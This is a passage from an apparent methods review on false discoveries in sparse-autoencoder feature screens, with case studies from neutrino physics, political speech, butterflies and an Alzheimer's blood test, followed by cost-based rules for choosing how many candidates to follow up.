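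A p-value calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Someone who picks the best of 20 unrelated features and tests it on the same data will get a p-value below 0.05 about 64% of the time.

A correction such as Bonferroni accounts for multiple testing only when the researcher can count the tests, so it usually misses the choices made in wording a feature's description. Someone who reads the texts that activate a feature might call it "worry about money" instead of "worry" because the narrower name fits the outcome better, and nobody knows how many other names they might have chosen.

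### Why selected effects look too large

Selection also inflates the estimated size of a real effect. Suppose a feature's average activation is 0.2 standard deviations higher in patients than in healthy people. With 200 people in each group, the estimate of this difference has a standard error of 0.1, so it usually falls between 0 and 0.4. If the screen keeps only features with a z-score above 3, this feature passes only when chance pushes its estimate above 0.3, even though the true difference is only 0.2.

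| People in the study | Chance that the feature passes | Average estimate when it passes (true value 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16% | 0.35 |
| 800 | 43% | 0.26 |
| 1,600 | 84% | 0.21 |

In the smallest study, a feature with no effect shows an average difference of 0.33 when it passes the cutoff, so the size of an estimate hardly helps separate real features from flukes. A stricter cutoff lets through fewer flukes, but the estimates that pass are more exaggerated. At a z-score of 4, which is closer to what a screen of thousands of features needs, every estimate that passes is at least twice the true value.

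An inflated effect estimate can make a replication too small. A researcher who trusts an estimate of 0.35 would calculate that about 250 people give an 80% chance of detecting the effect again. If the true effect is 0.2, that chance is only about 35%, so the replication will probably fail even though the effect is real. Reaching 80% power would require nearly 800 people. It is therefore safer to plan a replication around a deliberately reduced estimate.

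### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to screen the features on one part of the sample and test those that pass on the other, but this reduces statistical power. Suppose 100 of 16,384 features have the effect described above and the study has 1,600 people. Testing the whole sample with a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 would find about 25 of the 100. If the researcher instead screens the features on half the people at 0.001 and retests those that pass on the other half, again with a Bonferroni correction, only about 10 of the 100 pass both steps.

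If researchers chose only which feature to report, correcting for all the tests on the full sample is often better than splitting it. Splitting is worth the loss of statistical power when they also made choices they can't count, such as how to word descriptions. The second half of the sample also gives estimates of effect size that aren't inflated by selection, provided the researchers report all of them and not just the significant ones.

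Held-out data works only once. If a description fails and the researcher rewords it and tests it again on the same people, their data has become part of the search. Before opening the held-out data, it helps to freeze the SAE's weights, the rule for combining activations, the exact wording of each description, and the language model and prompt that will apply the description to new texts. The drawback is that mistakes noticed later have to stay in.

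Preregistration means publishing a dated plan of the analysis before seeing the results. It takes little besides time, and it lets other people check that the plan was fixed beforehand. It is less convincing for data that has been public for years, since nobody can show that they hadn't already looked at it. It also doesn't add data or remove confounders.

Testing in a new cohort, with different people and differently processed samples, protects against the peculiarities of the first data set. However, it is expensive, and a failure to replicate is harder to interpret because the effect may really differ between populations. Finally, researchers can run an experiment in which they change the supposed cause. This gives the strongest support for a causal claim, but it usually costs the most and is impossible for many questions.

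### What a random split leaves in place

A random split leaves any confounder in both parts. The national-parks feature from the earlier example tracks party in Congress only because of region. If a researcher finds this link in a random half of the 2,000 speeches and tests it on the other half, the p-value should be about 0.0003. The link would replicate easily there and in any other random part of the same collection.

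Holding out whole groups works better. A researcher could search the western speeches and test on the rest, or hold out one hospital, laboratory or year. In the parks example, the difference disappears within each region, so the feature would have no advantage in one region that could reappear in another. Splitting by group gives less precise results when there are few groups, and it can't reveal a problem that all the groups share.

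Near-duplicates cause another kind of leak. Movva and colleagues worked with headlines from the website Upworthy, which sometimes used the same headline in several experiments. Splitting by experiment alone would have put identical texts in both the training and the held-out data, so they also made sure that no headline appeared in both. They cut long congressional speeches into excerpts and kept all the excerpts from a speech on the same side of the split. Different speeches by the same politician could still land on both sides, so a feature that picks up one politician's habits could pass the held-out test.

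### Five separate samples in neutrino physics

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* has unusually careful separation between search and test. It studies PolarBERT, a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. The researchers took a million simulated events and divided them into five sets that did not overlap:

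| Use | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Training the SAE | 75% |
| Choosing the SAE's settings | 10% |
| Finding candidate features | 7% |
| Testing the candidates | 6% |
| Intervening on the model | 2% |

The researchers chose an SAE with 1,024 features by how well it reconstructed the model's activity, without using any physical labels. To be a main candidate, a feature had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.75 for some property of the events. It also had to keep tracking that property after they matched events on nuisance variables such as total brightness and number of light pulses. They fixed these rules before each held-out test and did not reselect features or adjust thresholds afterwards.

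The paper lists the 13 leading features for two properties, "clean" events and events dominated by a noisier type of pulse. Two features met the full standard, and the researchers kept one more as a weaker, secondary finding. Some of the rejected features looked excellent when judged by their top examples, the usual way of inspecting features. Among the 1% of events that activated one of them most strongly, clean events were 15 times as common as in the whole sample, so someone who named it from those examples would have called it a detector of clean events. But its AUROC was only 0.60, which fell to 0.51, close to guessing, after matching.

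The main feature for clean events had an AUROC of 0.913 in the search and 0.911 in the held-out test. The AUROC barely fell because the search used about 70,000 events and the effect was large. For the same reasons, chance was a smaller threat than confounding, and the study's lack of a formal error rate matters less than it would in a small medical sample. The matching eliminated so many candidates because of confounding.

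Retraining the SAE was a harder test than testing the features on new events. Across four training runs, a feature for clean events met all the criteria in three. The feature for noisy events met them in only one, although it had passed its held-out test with an AUROC of 0.84. The researchers also edited the input events, adding noisy pulses or removing pulses at random, and the features responded as expected from their names. Such experiments are easy to run because a computer can rerun the model on altered inputs.

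The paper also separates planned from unplanned results. One planned intervention gave the expected result in three of the four dictionaries. In the fourth, two features seemed to share the role, and intervening on both together gave the expected result. The researchers thought of this joint test only after seeing the single-feature test fail, so they label it post hoc and still report three out of four. However, all the data came from the same simulation, and none of these checks would reveal a feature that depends on a flaw in the simulator.

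### Sixty hypotheses from text

Movva and colleagues applied their method, HypotheSAEs, to three collections of text. The method uses SAE features to propose hypotheses in plain language, then tests those hypotheses as worded, without using the features again.

| Texts | Outcome | Training | Validation | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of Upworthy headlines | Which one got more clicks | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 |
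| Yelp restaurant reviews | Star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Excerpts of speeches in Congress, 2005–07 | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 |

The first step turns every text into a list of 1,536 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model and trains SAEs on these lists. The SAEs are small, with 288 features for the headlines, 1,024 for the reviews and 4,096 for the speeches. The second step fits a lasso regression to predict the outcome and adjusts the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.

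In the third step, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate a feature strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times per feature. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then applies each description to 200 texts, and the procedure keeps the description that best matches the feature's activations. Choosing the description without using the outcome removes one source of hidden selection.

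The researchers also prove a limit on how much can be lost in translation from feature to words. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in average outcome between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't, and $S(\hat{Z})$ the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the description. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

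If precision and recall are both 0.8 and at least 90% of texts neither have the feature nor fit the description, the limit is about 0.22. Most of the reported headline effects are smaller than that, so even a fairly accurate description could in principle miss the whole effect. The description therefore needs to be tested separately from the feature.

In that test, GPT-4o-mini marks which of the 20 descriptions fit each held-out text. A single regression then predicts the outcome from all 20 sets of marks. A hypothesis counts as confirmed if its coefficient has a p-value below 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests at 0.05. In each of the three collections, 15 of the 20 hypotheses passed, or 45 of 60 in total. If all 60 were false, the expected number of passes would be 0.15. On the same task, three other methods each produced between 20 and 24 significant hypotheses out of 60.

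The 15 that failed may still be true. The regression tests whether a description adds predictive information to the other 19, so a true description can fail because others in the list nearly repeat it. Several of the Yelp hypotheses, for example, concern rude staff. A description can also pass while predicting almost nothing on its own. "Discusses economic growth" is among the 15 significant hypotheses for Congress, but excerpts that fit it are only one percentage point more likely to come from a Republican than excerpts that don't. It predicts party only in combination with the other descriptions, so it would be a mistake to report it as a difference between the parties.

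A poorly worded description can also keep a good feature from being confirmed. In a side experiment on the Yelp reviews, the researchers compared the best and worst of ten descriptions for each of 20 features. For one feature, "disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while a vaguer description, about managers responding to complaints, explained 0.3%. They ran this comparison on the held-out reviews, so those reviews were technically part of the method's development, though that could hardly account for 15 significant findings.

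A longer list had a lower yield. Of 100 hypotheses about Congress, 33 were significant, and 28 of these stayed significant after adjustment for 300 phrases that economists had already linked to the two parties. This is good evidence that the method finds things that phrase counts miss.

Confirming a finding on a random sample of speeches from the same Congress is weaker evidence about how Republicans and Democrats differ in general than about how they differed in that Congress. Among the original 20 hypotheses, the three strongest signs of a Republican speaker were the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", mentions of Senate committee hearings and mentions of the Senate's voting schedule. Republicans controlled the Senate in those years, and the majority party runs its schedule. These findings would hold in any random sample of that Congress but might well reverse in one with a Democratic majority.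 Speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority would therefore be a much more informative second test than another random sample.

The headline findings have a different gap, which is that they don't isolate the effect of surprise. Upworthy showed its headlines to readers at random, so differences between readers don't explain why one headline got more clicks than another. But the writers decided which headlines expressed surprise, and they may have changed other things at the same time. To test surprise itself, someone would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they express surprise and show them to new readers.

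### Discovering concepts and acting on them

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to this kind of search than to tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. It was partly a response to two large evaluations with disappointing results. In one, a classifier built on SAE features did no better than one built directly on the model's activations, across 113 tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players. In the other, simple prompting beat SAEs both at detecting a given concept and at making a model write about it.

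In all those tasks, the concept is specified in advance, and Peng and colleagues give reasons to expect SAEs to perform poorly in that case. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier trained on the originals has an advantage. Prompting is also hard to beat because language models are trained to follow instructions. But when someone asks what predicts clicks on headlines, the concept is what they are trying to find. A prompt or a classifier for one concept doesn't help much with that, whereas an SAE supplies a list of possible answers.

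If an SAE feature misses half the examples of its concept, anyone who uses it as a detector will miss them too. A researcher can instead use the feature to form a hypothesis, write it down, and test it on fresh data labeled without the feature. A false hypothesis should fail this test, which helps prevent false discoveries. It also matters less that features change from one SAE to the next, because another laboratory can test the written hypothesis without the original SAE.

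The neutrino results fit the distinction. A classifier trained on all of PolarBERT's activations separated events with large direction errors from those with small ones at an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the tests for that property. Researchers who already knew they wanted to predict errors could use the classifier and did not need an SAE.

Peng and colleagues argue that many questions in social science, health and AI auditing involve unknown concepts. They are replying to researchers who think the most important problems, such as controlling what a model does, involve known ones. Others may think the division between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, and Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs might yet do well with known concepts.

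In the paper, "unknown" means only that the researcher couldn't say in advance which concept would answer the question. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, and the discovery was that it predicts clicks. Evidence that SAEs find useful combinations of familiar ideas doesn't show that they find ideas nobody has had. Another reason for caution is that much of the positive evidence comes from HypotheSAEs, which was developed by the same five people who wrote the paper.

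Later testing also catches only false leads, so nothing in the process will reveal that the dictionary lacks a feature for a rare concept. Fresh labels are easy to get for text because a language model can apply a description to thousands of documents. But for a protein or DNA feature that matches no existing annotation, the check that makes unreliable features tolerable may require laboratory experiments.

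### What rediscovery says about new findings

Scientists often test a discovery method by checking whether it finds what they already know. In the butterfly study by Beattie and colleagues, between 11 and 13 of the 15 top-ranked features matched known diagnostic traits (60% to 100%, depending on the pair of subspecies). The ranking had no error control. The researchers also trained SAEs on two layers of the vision model with several sparsity settings, then took the top features from the layer that separated the subspecies better. Choosing the layer this way is reasonable for a ranking, but any p-value would have to account for the whole search.

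A single co-author judged every match, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often that person would see a known trait in a randomly chosen feature. If half of all wing features resemble something in a field guide, a useless ranking would still produce about seven or eight matches out of 15. Mixing low-ranked features into the list, without telling the specialist which were which, would have settled this with little extra work.

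Still, the top feature for every pair was a known trait, so the method can rank subtle, real differences first among thousands of features. A method that failed this test would not be worth using to look for new traits.

Success is weaker evidence of how many of its new findings would be true. The known traits make the whole list look reliable, as the obvious features did in the earlier disease example, but any false discoveries are among the two to four features that matched no known trait.

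Known traits are probably also easier to find than unknown ones, since people usually notice conspicuous things first. Beattie and colleagues saw a related pattern when they applied SAEs to photographs of fish with ten labelled body parts. Seven parts had a feature that matched reasonably well, and parts that took up less of the images were harder to recover. A trait that biologists have overlooked may well be small or rare, so the success rate for known traits probably overstates the rate for unknown ones.

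To learn whether the unmatched features reflect new findings, researchers would have to follow them up. They could write down what each feature seems to detect, have people measure it on new specimens without knowing which subspecies each belongs to, and count how many of the differences appear again.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire and Prima Mente, the company that built the DNA model Pleiades, drew a new hypothesis from the model and tested it on people from another cohort. They found that the lengths of DNA fragments in blood help to detect Alzheimer's disease. This is one of the few cases where researchers have taken an SAE feature as far as an outside test, though the account comes from the companies themselves.

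Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the model's last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's predictions. Ranking the features by this estimate produced the nine that track fragment length.

To test the idea without the model, they calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave the 2,478 candidate measures. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the 81 people, ran the selection on each, and kept the 11 measures chosen in at least 90 of them.

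This procedure removes measures that depend on one or two unusual people, but it doesn't control false discoveries. Every bootstrap sample is drawn from the same 81 people, so if a measure happens to differ between the patients and the healthy people in this group, it will differ in most of the samples too. Some of the 2,478 candidates probably differ by chance in this way. The classifier that pointed to fragment length was also trained on data from these 81 people.

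The claim therefore depends on the test on 25 people from a separate cohort, called OPTIMA. These people differed from the first group in age, in how doctors diagnosed them, and possibly in how laboratories handled their samples. The companies scored six simple classifiers on them.

| Measures in the classifier | AUROC in 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
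| Chemical marks (methylation) | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so there is some evidence of a real signal. There is only weak evidence for Goodfire's further claim that fragment length generalises better than the kinds of measure in earlier research. If the errors in the first two rows were independent, a difference of 0.23 would have a p-value of about 0.16. Both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so a paired test might give a clearer answer in either direction. The 0.84 figure also needs some caution, because it is the best of six results on a very small group.

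On a data set of people with Parkinson's disease, the final classifier did no better than guessing (0.51). This suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease, but it could still be detecting differences in how laboratories collected the Alzheimer's samples. To reduce such effects, the team had replaced each person's raw measurements with ranks across the genome. Ranking removes any shift that affects all regions equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others.

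No outside assessment of the classifier appears to have been published yet. Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way. Fragment length is still a candidate that has passed one small independent test. This is stronger evidence than most SAE findings have, but a diagnostic test would need much more.

### What to report at each stage

Readers can judge a finding only if they know the number of tests at each stage, the null hypothesis, the error rate the researchers controlled and the data they used. The entries for the 20 HypotheSAEs findings about Congress would be as follows.

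| Stage | Tests run | Null hypothesis | Error rate | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 4,096 features in one regression that keeps 20, after a search over dictionary sizes | None | None | 114,000 excerpts for fitting, 16,000 for tuning |
| Description | Three descriptions for each of the 20 features | None; the best match wins | None | 200 excerpts per feature |
| Held-out test | 20 | The description adds nothing to the other 19 | Family-wise, 5% | 12,000 excerpts from other speeches |
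| New cohort | Still to do | The description has no link to party in another Congress | To be fixed in advance | Speeches from years with a Democratic majority |

An entry of "none" is acceptable for a screen, as long as the paper presents the result as a list of leads. An error rate from one row is misleading when it appears next to a claim that belongs in another, for example when the 5% from the held-out test accompanies a statement about how the parties have always differed.

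Papers should also report the candidates that failed at each stage, with their estimated effects. The neutrino paper does this for its leading candidates, so readers can see that the features with the most striking examples failed. Without the failures, readers can't calculate what share of a laboratory's candidates survive testing, and the next team can't estimate how many of its own will.

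## How many false leads are affordable when follow-up is costly

A laboratory that knows roughly what share of its candidates are false still has to decide how many to test. The right number depends on what a test costs and what a true finding is worth, so a false discovery rate that suits one project can be far too strict or too loose for another.

### The break-even point for one candidate

Let $C$ be the cost of following up a candidate, $B$ the value of the finding if it is true, and $\ell$ the local false discovery rate, the probability that this particular candidate is false. Assume for now that the follow-up always gives the right answer. The researcher pays $C$ either way and gains $B$ with probability $1-\ell$, so the test is worth running when

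$$(1-\ell)B > C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \ell < 1 - \frac{C}{B}$$

If a true finding is worth 20 times as much as the test costs, a candidate is worth testing as long as its probability of being false is below 95% (1 − 1/20). If a true finding is worth only 1.25 times as much, the limit is 20% (1 − 0.8).

*Reliably determining which genes have a high posterior probability of differential expression* arrives at the same cutoff by counting mistakes. If each false discovery costs $c$ and each missed one costs $c'$, a researcher should select a gene when its probability of being null is at most

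$$\frac{1}{c/c' + 1}$$

Testing a false candidate wastes $C$, and skipping a true one gives up $B - C$. Substituting these for $c$ and $c'$ gives $1 - C/B$ again. According to *Asymptotic Theory of Dependent Bayesian Multiple Testing Procedures Under Possible Model Misspecification* (2016), statisticians have widely used a loss function of this kind since 2004.

The limit applies to the weakest candidate the laboratory tests, so the list as a whole contains a smaller share of false leads. The table applies this limit to the earlier example, in which 100 of 16,384 features track the outcome.

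| Value of a true finding | Limit on $\ell$ | Real features tested | False features tested | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25C$ | 20% | 12 | 1 | 9% |
| $5C$ | 80% | 43 | 48 | 53% |
| $20C$ | 95% | 65 | 256 | 80% |

Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.10 would select about 13 real features here and one or two false ones, nearly the same list as in the first row. A researcher who uses it to choose what to follow up is therefore acting as if a true finding were worth barely more than one follow-up test. If a true finding is worth 20 tests, that short list yields a net gain of about $250C$, while the list that is 80% false yields about $980C$.

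Follow-up tests can also miss true findings. If a test detects them only 80% of the time, $0.8B$ replaces $B$. This lowers the limit only from 95% to 94% when $B = 20C$, but to zero when $B = 1.25C$, where testing even a candidate that is certainly true gains nothing. Estimates of $\ell$ are often rough too, but a small error near the limit matters little because a candidate at the limit only breaks even.

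### Budgets, unequal costs and missed effects

*FDR and Bayesian Multiple Comparisons Rules* (Muller, Parmigiani and Rice, 2006) derives the selection rule from what the researcher gains or loses by each decision. One of its loss functions leads to a variant of Benjamini-Hochberg that sorts candidates by their probability of being real instead of by p-value. Other loss functions, such as those that give some errors more weight than others, lead to different rules.

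The same approach works when the budget won't cover every worthwhile candidate. The researcher should rank candidates by expected value per dollar, $(1-\ell)B/C$, and test from the top. For example, $20,000 could pay for one experiment on a candidate that has a 30% chance of being false, or for ten $2,000 experiments on candidates that each have a 90% chance of being false. The first option yields 0.7 true findings on average and the second yields one, so if all the findings would be equally valuable, the ten cheaper experiments are the better use of the money.

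In *An economic framework to prioritize confirmatory tests after a high-throughput screen*, Swamidass, Bittker and colleagues (2010) argue that how many hits to confirm is an economic question, and that fixing a false discovery rate in advance leads to irrational strategies. They propose tracking the marginal cost of discovery instead. In the notation above, the next true finding costs $C/(1-\ell)$. If each test costs $20,000 and each candidate is 95% likely to be false, that is $400,000. A laboratory should stop testing when this cost exceeds $B$.

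This calculation counts a missed finding as a lost opportunity worth $B - C$. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* uses a similar measure for Eve, a robot that screens compounds. It takes the money saved on compounds that Eve doesn't screen and subtracts the cost of missed hits and extra rounds of learning. When a miss does further harm, as when a researcher overlooks a sign that a drug is dangerous, $B$ should also include the harm that a test would prevent.

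Scores that combine percentages can hide these costs. In *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) take the share of all true hits that a selection contains and subtract $\lambda$ times the share of the selection that is false, with a further penalty for leaving candidates undecided. They describe $\lambda$ as the cost of a wasted test relative to the benefit of a true discovery. But the first share is divided by the number of true hits and the second by the size of the selection, so the weight of a false positive relative to a hit changes with the number of candidates selected. Their main data set has 41,127 compounds, of which 1,443 are active against HIV. With $\lambda = 1$, one false positive counts 3.5 times as much as one hit when 411 compounds are selected, but only 0.07 times as much when half of all compounds are selected. A laboratory that spends the same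 amount on every test would do better to score selections in dollars.

Whether to correct for multiple tests at all also depends on costs. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that a correction is appropriate to the extent that research costs stay fixed as the number of hypotheses grows, and unnecessary if costs rise in proportion to that number. They designed their model for settings such as drug approval, but it suggests why the need for correction differs between the two stages of a feature search. Testing 16,384 features costs hardly more than testing one, whereas 200 laboratory experiments cost 200 times as much as one.

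### A cheap replication before the laboratory

Suppose 200 candidates pass a screen, 10% of them are true, and each laboratory test costs $20,000. Testing all 200 costs $4 million and confirms 20, or $200,000 per true finding.

Now add a replication in a separate data set for $500 per candidate, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate.

| Stage | True candidates left | False candidates left | Cost of the stage |
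|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 20 | 180 | – |
| Replication of all 200 | 16 | 9 | $100,000 |
| Laboratory test of the 25 that pass | 16 | 0 | $500,000 |

The total is $600,000, or $37,500 per true finding. Of the candidates that reach the laboratory, 36% are false, down from 90%.

The saving means missing four true findings, which are among the 175 candidates that failed the replication. Testing those 175 would cost $3.5 million, or $875,000 for each of the four. That might be worth paying in a search for a cancer drug, but probably not for an interesting protein motif.

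Geneticists adopted two-stage designs for the same reason, measuring every variant in some of the people and only the promising variants in the rest. *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs* reports that this can save money even when each measurement costs much more in the second stage.

Treating the second stage of such a study as a separate replication often loses efficiency, and geneticists now widely combine the data from both stages, according to Pan, Li and colleagues (2011) in *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies*. Skol and colleagues set out this joint analysis in 2006, and *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* credits them with showing that it roughly keeps its overall error rate if it corrects for all the original tests. *Joint analysis of case-parents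 trio and unrelated case-control designs* compared the two approaches on simulated arthritis data. The joint analysis needed a slightly higher cutoff (4.547 against 4.512) but found more variants near the genes that mattered.

In the earlier example of 1,600 people, a researcher would find about 10 of the 100 real features by splitting the sample, about 18 with a joint analysis, and about 25 by testing every feature on everyone. Geneticists accept finding 18 instead of 25 because measuring fewer variants saves money. Once a model has processed an input, all its features are available, so a feature screen saves nothing by leaving some out.

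### When the false candidates share a confounder

The 5% false positive rate in the example assumes that the false candidates arose by chance. If many of them respond to something like the scanner a hospital uses, and the replication data come from the same hospitals, they will pass replication as easily as the true ones. The table assumes that every such confounded candidate passes and that the laboratory test then shows that it is false.

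| False candidates that share the confounder | Candidates sent to the laboratory | Total cost | Cost per true finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | $600,000 | $37,500 |
| 90 of 180 | about 110 | $2.3 million | $144,000 |
| All 180 | 196 | $4.0 million | $251,000 |

In the last row, the replication costs $100,000 and removes four true candidates but no false ones. Replication starts to cost more than it saves when about three quarters of the false candidates share the confounder.

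A very high pass rate is a warning. If 10% of the candidates are true, about 25 of the 200 should pass. If 196 pass, a shared bias could explain the result as well as an excellent screen could.

Testing a random sample of ten survivors in the laboratory can distinguish between these explanations. If the false share is 36%, eight or more of the ten would be false less than 1% of the time. If all the false candidates share the confounder, that result would occur about 96% of the time. The sample costs $200,000, much less than testing all 196.

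Leek, Taub and Rasgon (2012), in *A statistical approach to selecting and confirming validation targets in -omics experiments*, recommend checking any long list of hits by testing a random sample. Most laboratories test only the top few hits, which gives little evidence about the rest. In a data set where a second technology had measured all 805 genes, the top 20 hits were all real. Random samples of 20 from the 591 genes selected at an FDR of 10% contained an average of 1.65 false hits, close to the expected two.

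They also reexamined a published list of 388 gene segments with a reported FDR below 1%. The researchers who compiled the list had tested 31 of the segments, and three were false positives. This implies that between 4% and 25% of the list was false, although the 31 were not a random sample.

Sampling is also much cheaper and faster than checking every gene. By their estimates, confirming all 6,742 genes from one experiment would cost about $2.5 million and take a research assistant nearly four years. Confirming a random sample of about 240 would cost $88,000 and take less than two months.

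### Error rates in other fields

Drug screening accepts many false leads early on because the early tests are cheap. *Stem cell-based approaches for developmental neurotoxicity testing* reports that screening one compound sometimes costs more than $1.50. Müller, Feierberg and colleagues (2014) write in *HTS explorer* that the laboratory at AstraZeneca tests each compound once, retests the hits, and then measures the confirmed hits at a range of concentrations. This last step takes the most resources.

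*Maximizing gain in high-throughput screening using conformal prediction* assigns a cost of 6, 10 or 14 units to testing a compound and a gain of 400 to finding a hit. These values were chosen so that four real screening campaigns would roughly break even. By the rule above, a compound is worth testing even if its chance of being inactive is as high as 98.5% at the lowest cost or 96.5% at the highest.

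Screens that switch genes off one at a time run tens of thousands of tests, with rarely more than three repeat measurements for each, as Cao, Xie and colleagues (2009) point out in *Bayesian optimal discovery procedure for simultaneous significance testing*. With three measurements per group, a difference would have to be about 39 times its standard error to pass an ordinary t-test with a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 genes. Pooling information about measurement noise across genes helps a lot, but a laboratory with so little data still has to choose between finding almost nothing and accepting a looser threshold and retesting the hits.

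Two-stage genetic studies use a lenient threshold to choose which variants are worth the cost of follow-up, then a strict one to choose which findings to publish. The arthritis study mentioned above passed variants on at a threshold of 0.10, so about 900 of its 9,187 variants would reach the second stage by chance alone. Its final threshold allowed only a 5% chance of even one false positive in the whole study.

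### What happened to genetic leads in drug development

In drug development, statistically solid leads succeed more often. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared 29,476 pairings of drug targets and diseases with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. A drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from its first human trial to the market when genetics linked its target to the disease. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases that a single gene can cause.

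Only about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval, so a ratio of 2.6 implies a success rate of a little under 25% with genetic support and about 9% without. Roughly three quarters of the supported programmes still fail, and a failure can be extremely expensive, but companies continue because a success is so valuable. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* puts the cost of bringing a drug to market at more than $2 billion and the time at 10 to 15 years. About half of the failures are due to lack of efficacy, and many happen in the late, expensive trials.

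The yield per association is far lower. Before 2020, genome-wide studies had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes, and one of these (0.46%) was the target of a marketed drug and lacked single-gene evidence. Of 645 genes added since then, two (0.31%) met the same criteria. Of 19 genes with single-gene evidence, four (21%) were targets of marketed drugs.

These yields aren't false discovery rates, because most of the associations are probably real. But the nearest gene may not be the one responsible, a drug may be unable to reach that gene's protein, or nobody may have tried to develop one. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have taken only 1.1% of the genetically supported pairs into clinical trials. For a feature screen, $B$ should therefore be the value of a useful result multiplied by the chance that a true finding leads to one. Researchers who leave out that chance will set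 their limit on $\ell$ too high.

*ct-validation*, a 2026 software package for such comparisons, notes that the ratio of 2.6 is also hard to reproduce because it depends on proprietary data. A more serious problem is that most of the drugs did not start from genetic evidence, so the benefit of choosing targets that way remains unclear. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes this point about earlier estimates, but it applies here too. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) provides some forward-looking evidence, finding that the advantage of single-gene evidence also held for later successes.

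### Costs outside the laboratory's budget

A value of $C$ taken from a laboratory's accounts leaves out the costs and harms to other people. If a false candidate reaches a clinical trial, patients take the risks of a treatment that can't help them and may miss one that could. *Prediction of Acute Liver Injury Trajectory in Patients Following Acetaminophen Overdose* uses $30,000 as the cost of treating one patient in a trial. At that price, a 300-patient trial would cost $9 million, not counting any harm to the patients.

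False claims in databases cost their later users money. Suppose a laboratory adds an annotation to a public database without testing it, because the experiment would cost $20,000. If the annotation is false and 50 other teams each spend $500 on work that relies on it, they waste $25,000, more than the experiment would have cost. No team sees the total, and the laboratory that skipped the experiment doesn't pay for it. Feature screens make this worse when they use the same database to name new features, because they spread the error to those names.

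The limit is very different when someone acts on a claim without testing it. Let $H$ be the harm from acting on a false claim. Acting pays only if

$$(1-\ell)B > \ell H, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \ell < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If acting on a false claim does 19 times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, acting is justified only when the claim has at most a 5% chance of being false. A feature with a 90% chance of being a false lead can therefore be well worth testing in a laboratory but far too uncertain to change a patient's treatment.

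Automated research makes untested claims more common because software can move to the next step without anyone checking the last one. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a small error that became the basis for further decisions. If five successive steps each depend on a claim with an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that all five claims are true is 59%.

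### The case against strict thresholds

Critics of strict thresholds point out that false positives are easier to notice than missed discoveries. A laboratory knows when it has wasted $20,000 on a false lead, but nobody can list the real features that fell below a cutoff. Such misses are rarely counted, but Swamidass and colleagues counted some in their work on compound screening. They used economic criteria to decide how many compounds to retest, and found 157 active ones that at least one earlier experiment had wrongly labelled inactive.

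A stricter test can also cost money directly. The liver-injury study models a trial that can screen 350 patients a year at $500 each and has fixed costs of $3 million a year. If the trial needs 100 patients and one in five of those screened qualifies, screening takes about 17 months. If a stricter test qualifies only one in ten, screening takes nearly three years. The delay and extra screening add about $4.5 million in costs, which is more than the $3 million it costs to treat all 100 patients.

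Minikel and colleagues found that small genetic effects predicted drug success about as well as large ones, which is a good reason not to discard small effects. People sometimes cite this result as a third argument for a looser cutoff, but it is a stronger argument for collecting more data. A small effect can have strong evidence behind it, and geneticists usually found these effects by enlarging their studies while keeping the threshold of 5 in 100 million.

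I think the critics are right about leads, as long as the follow-up happens. A fixed cutoff imposes one judgement about costs on every reader. If a paper instead lists its candidates with an estimated $\ell$ for each, a team whose test costs $500 can go further down the list than a team whose test costs $20,000.

### Automated follow-up with error control

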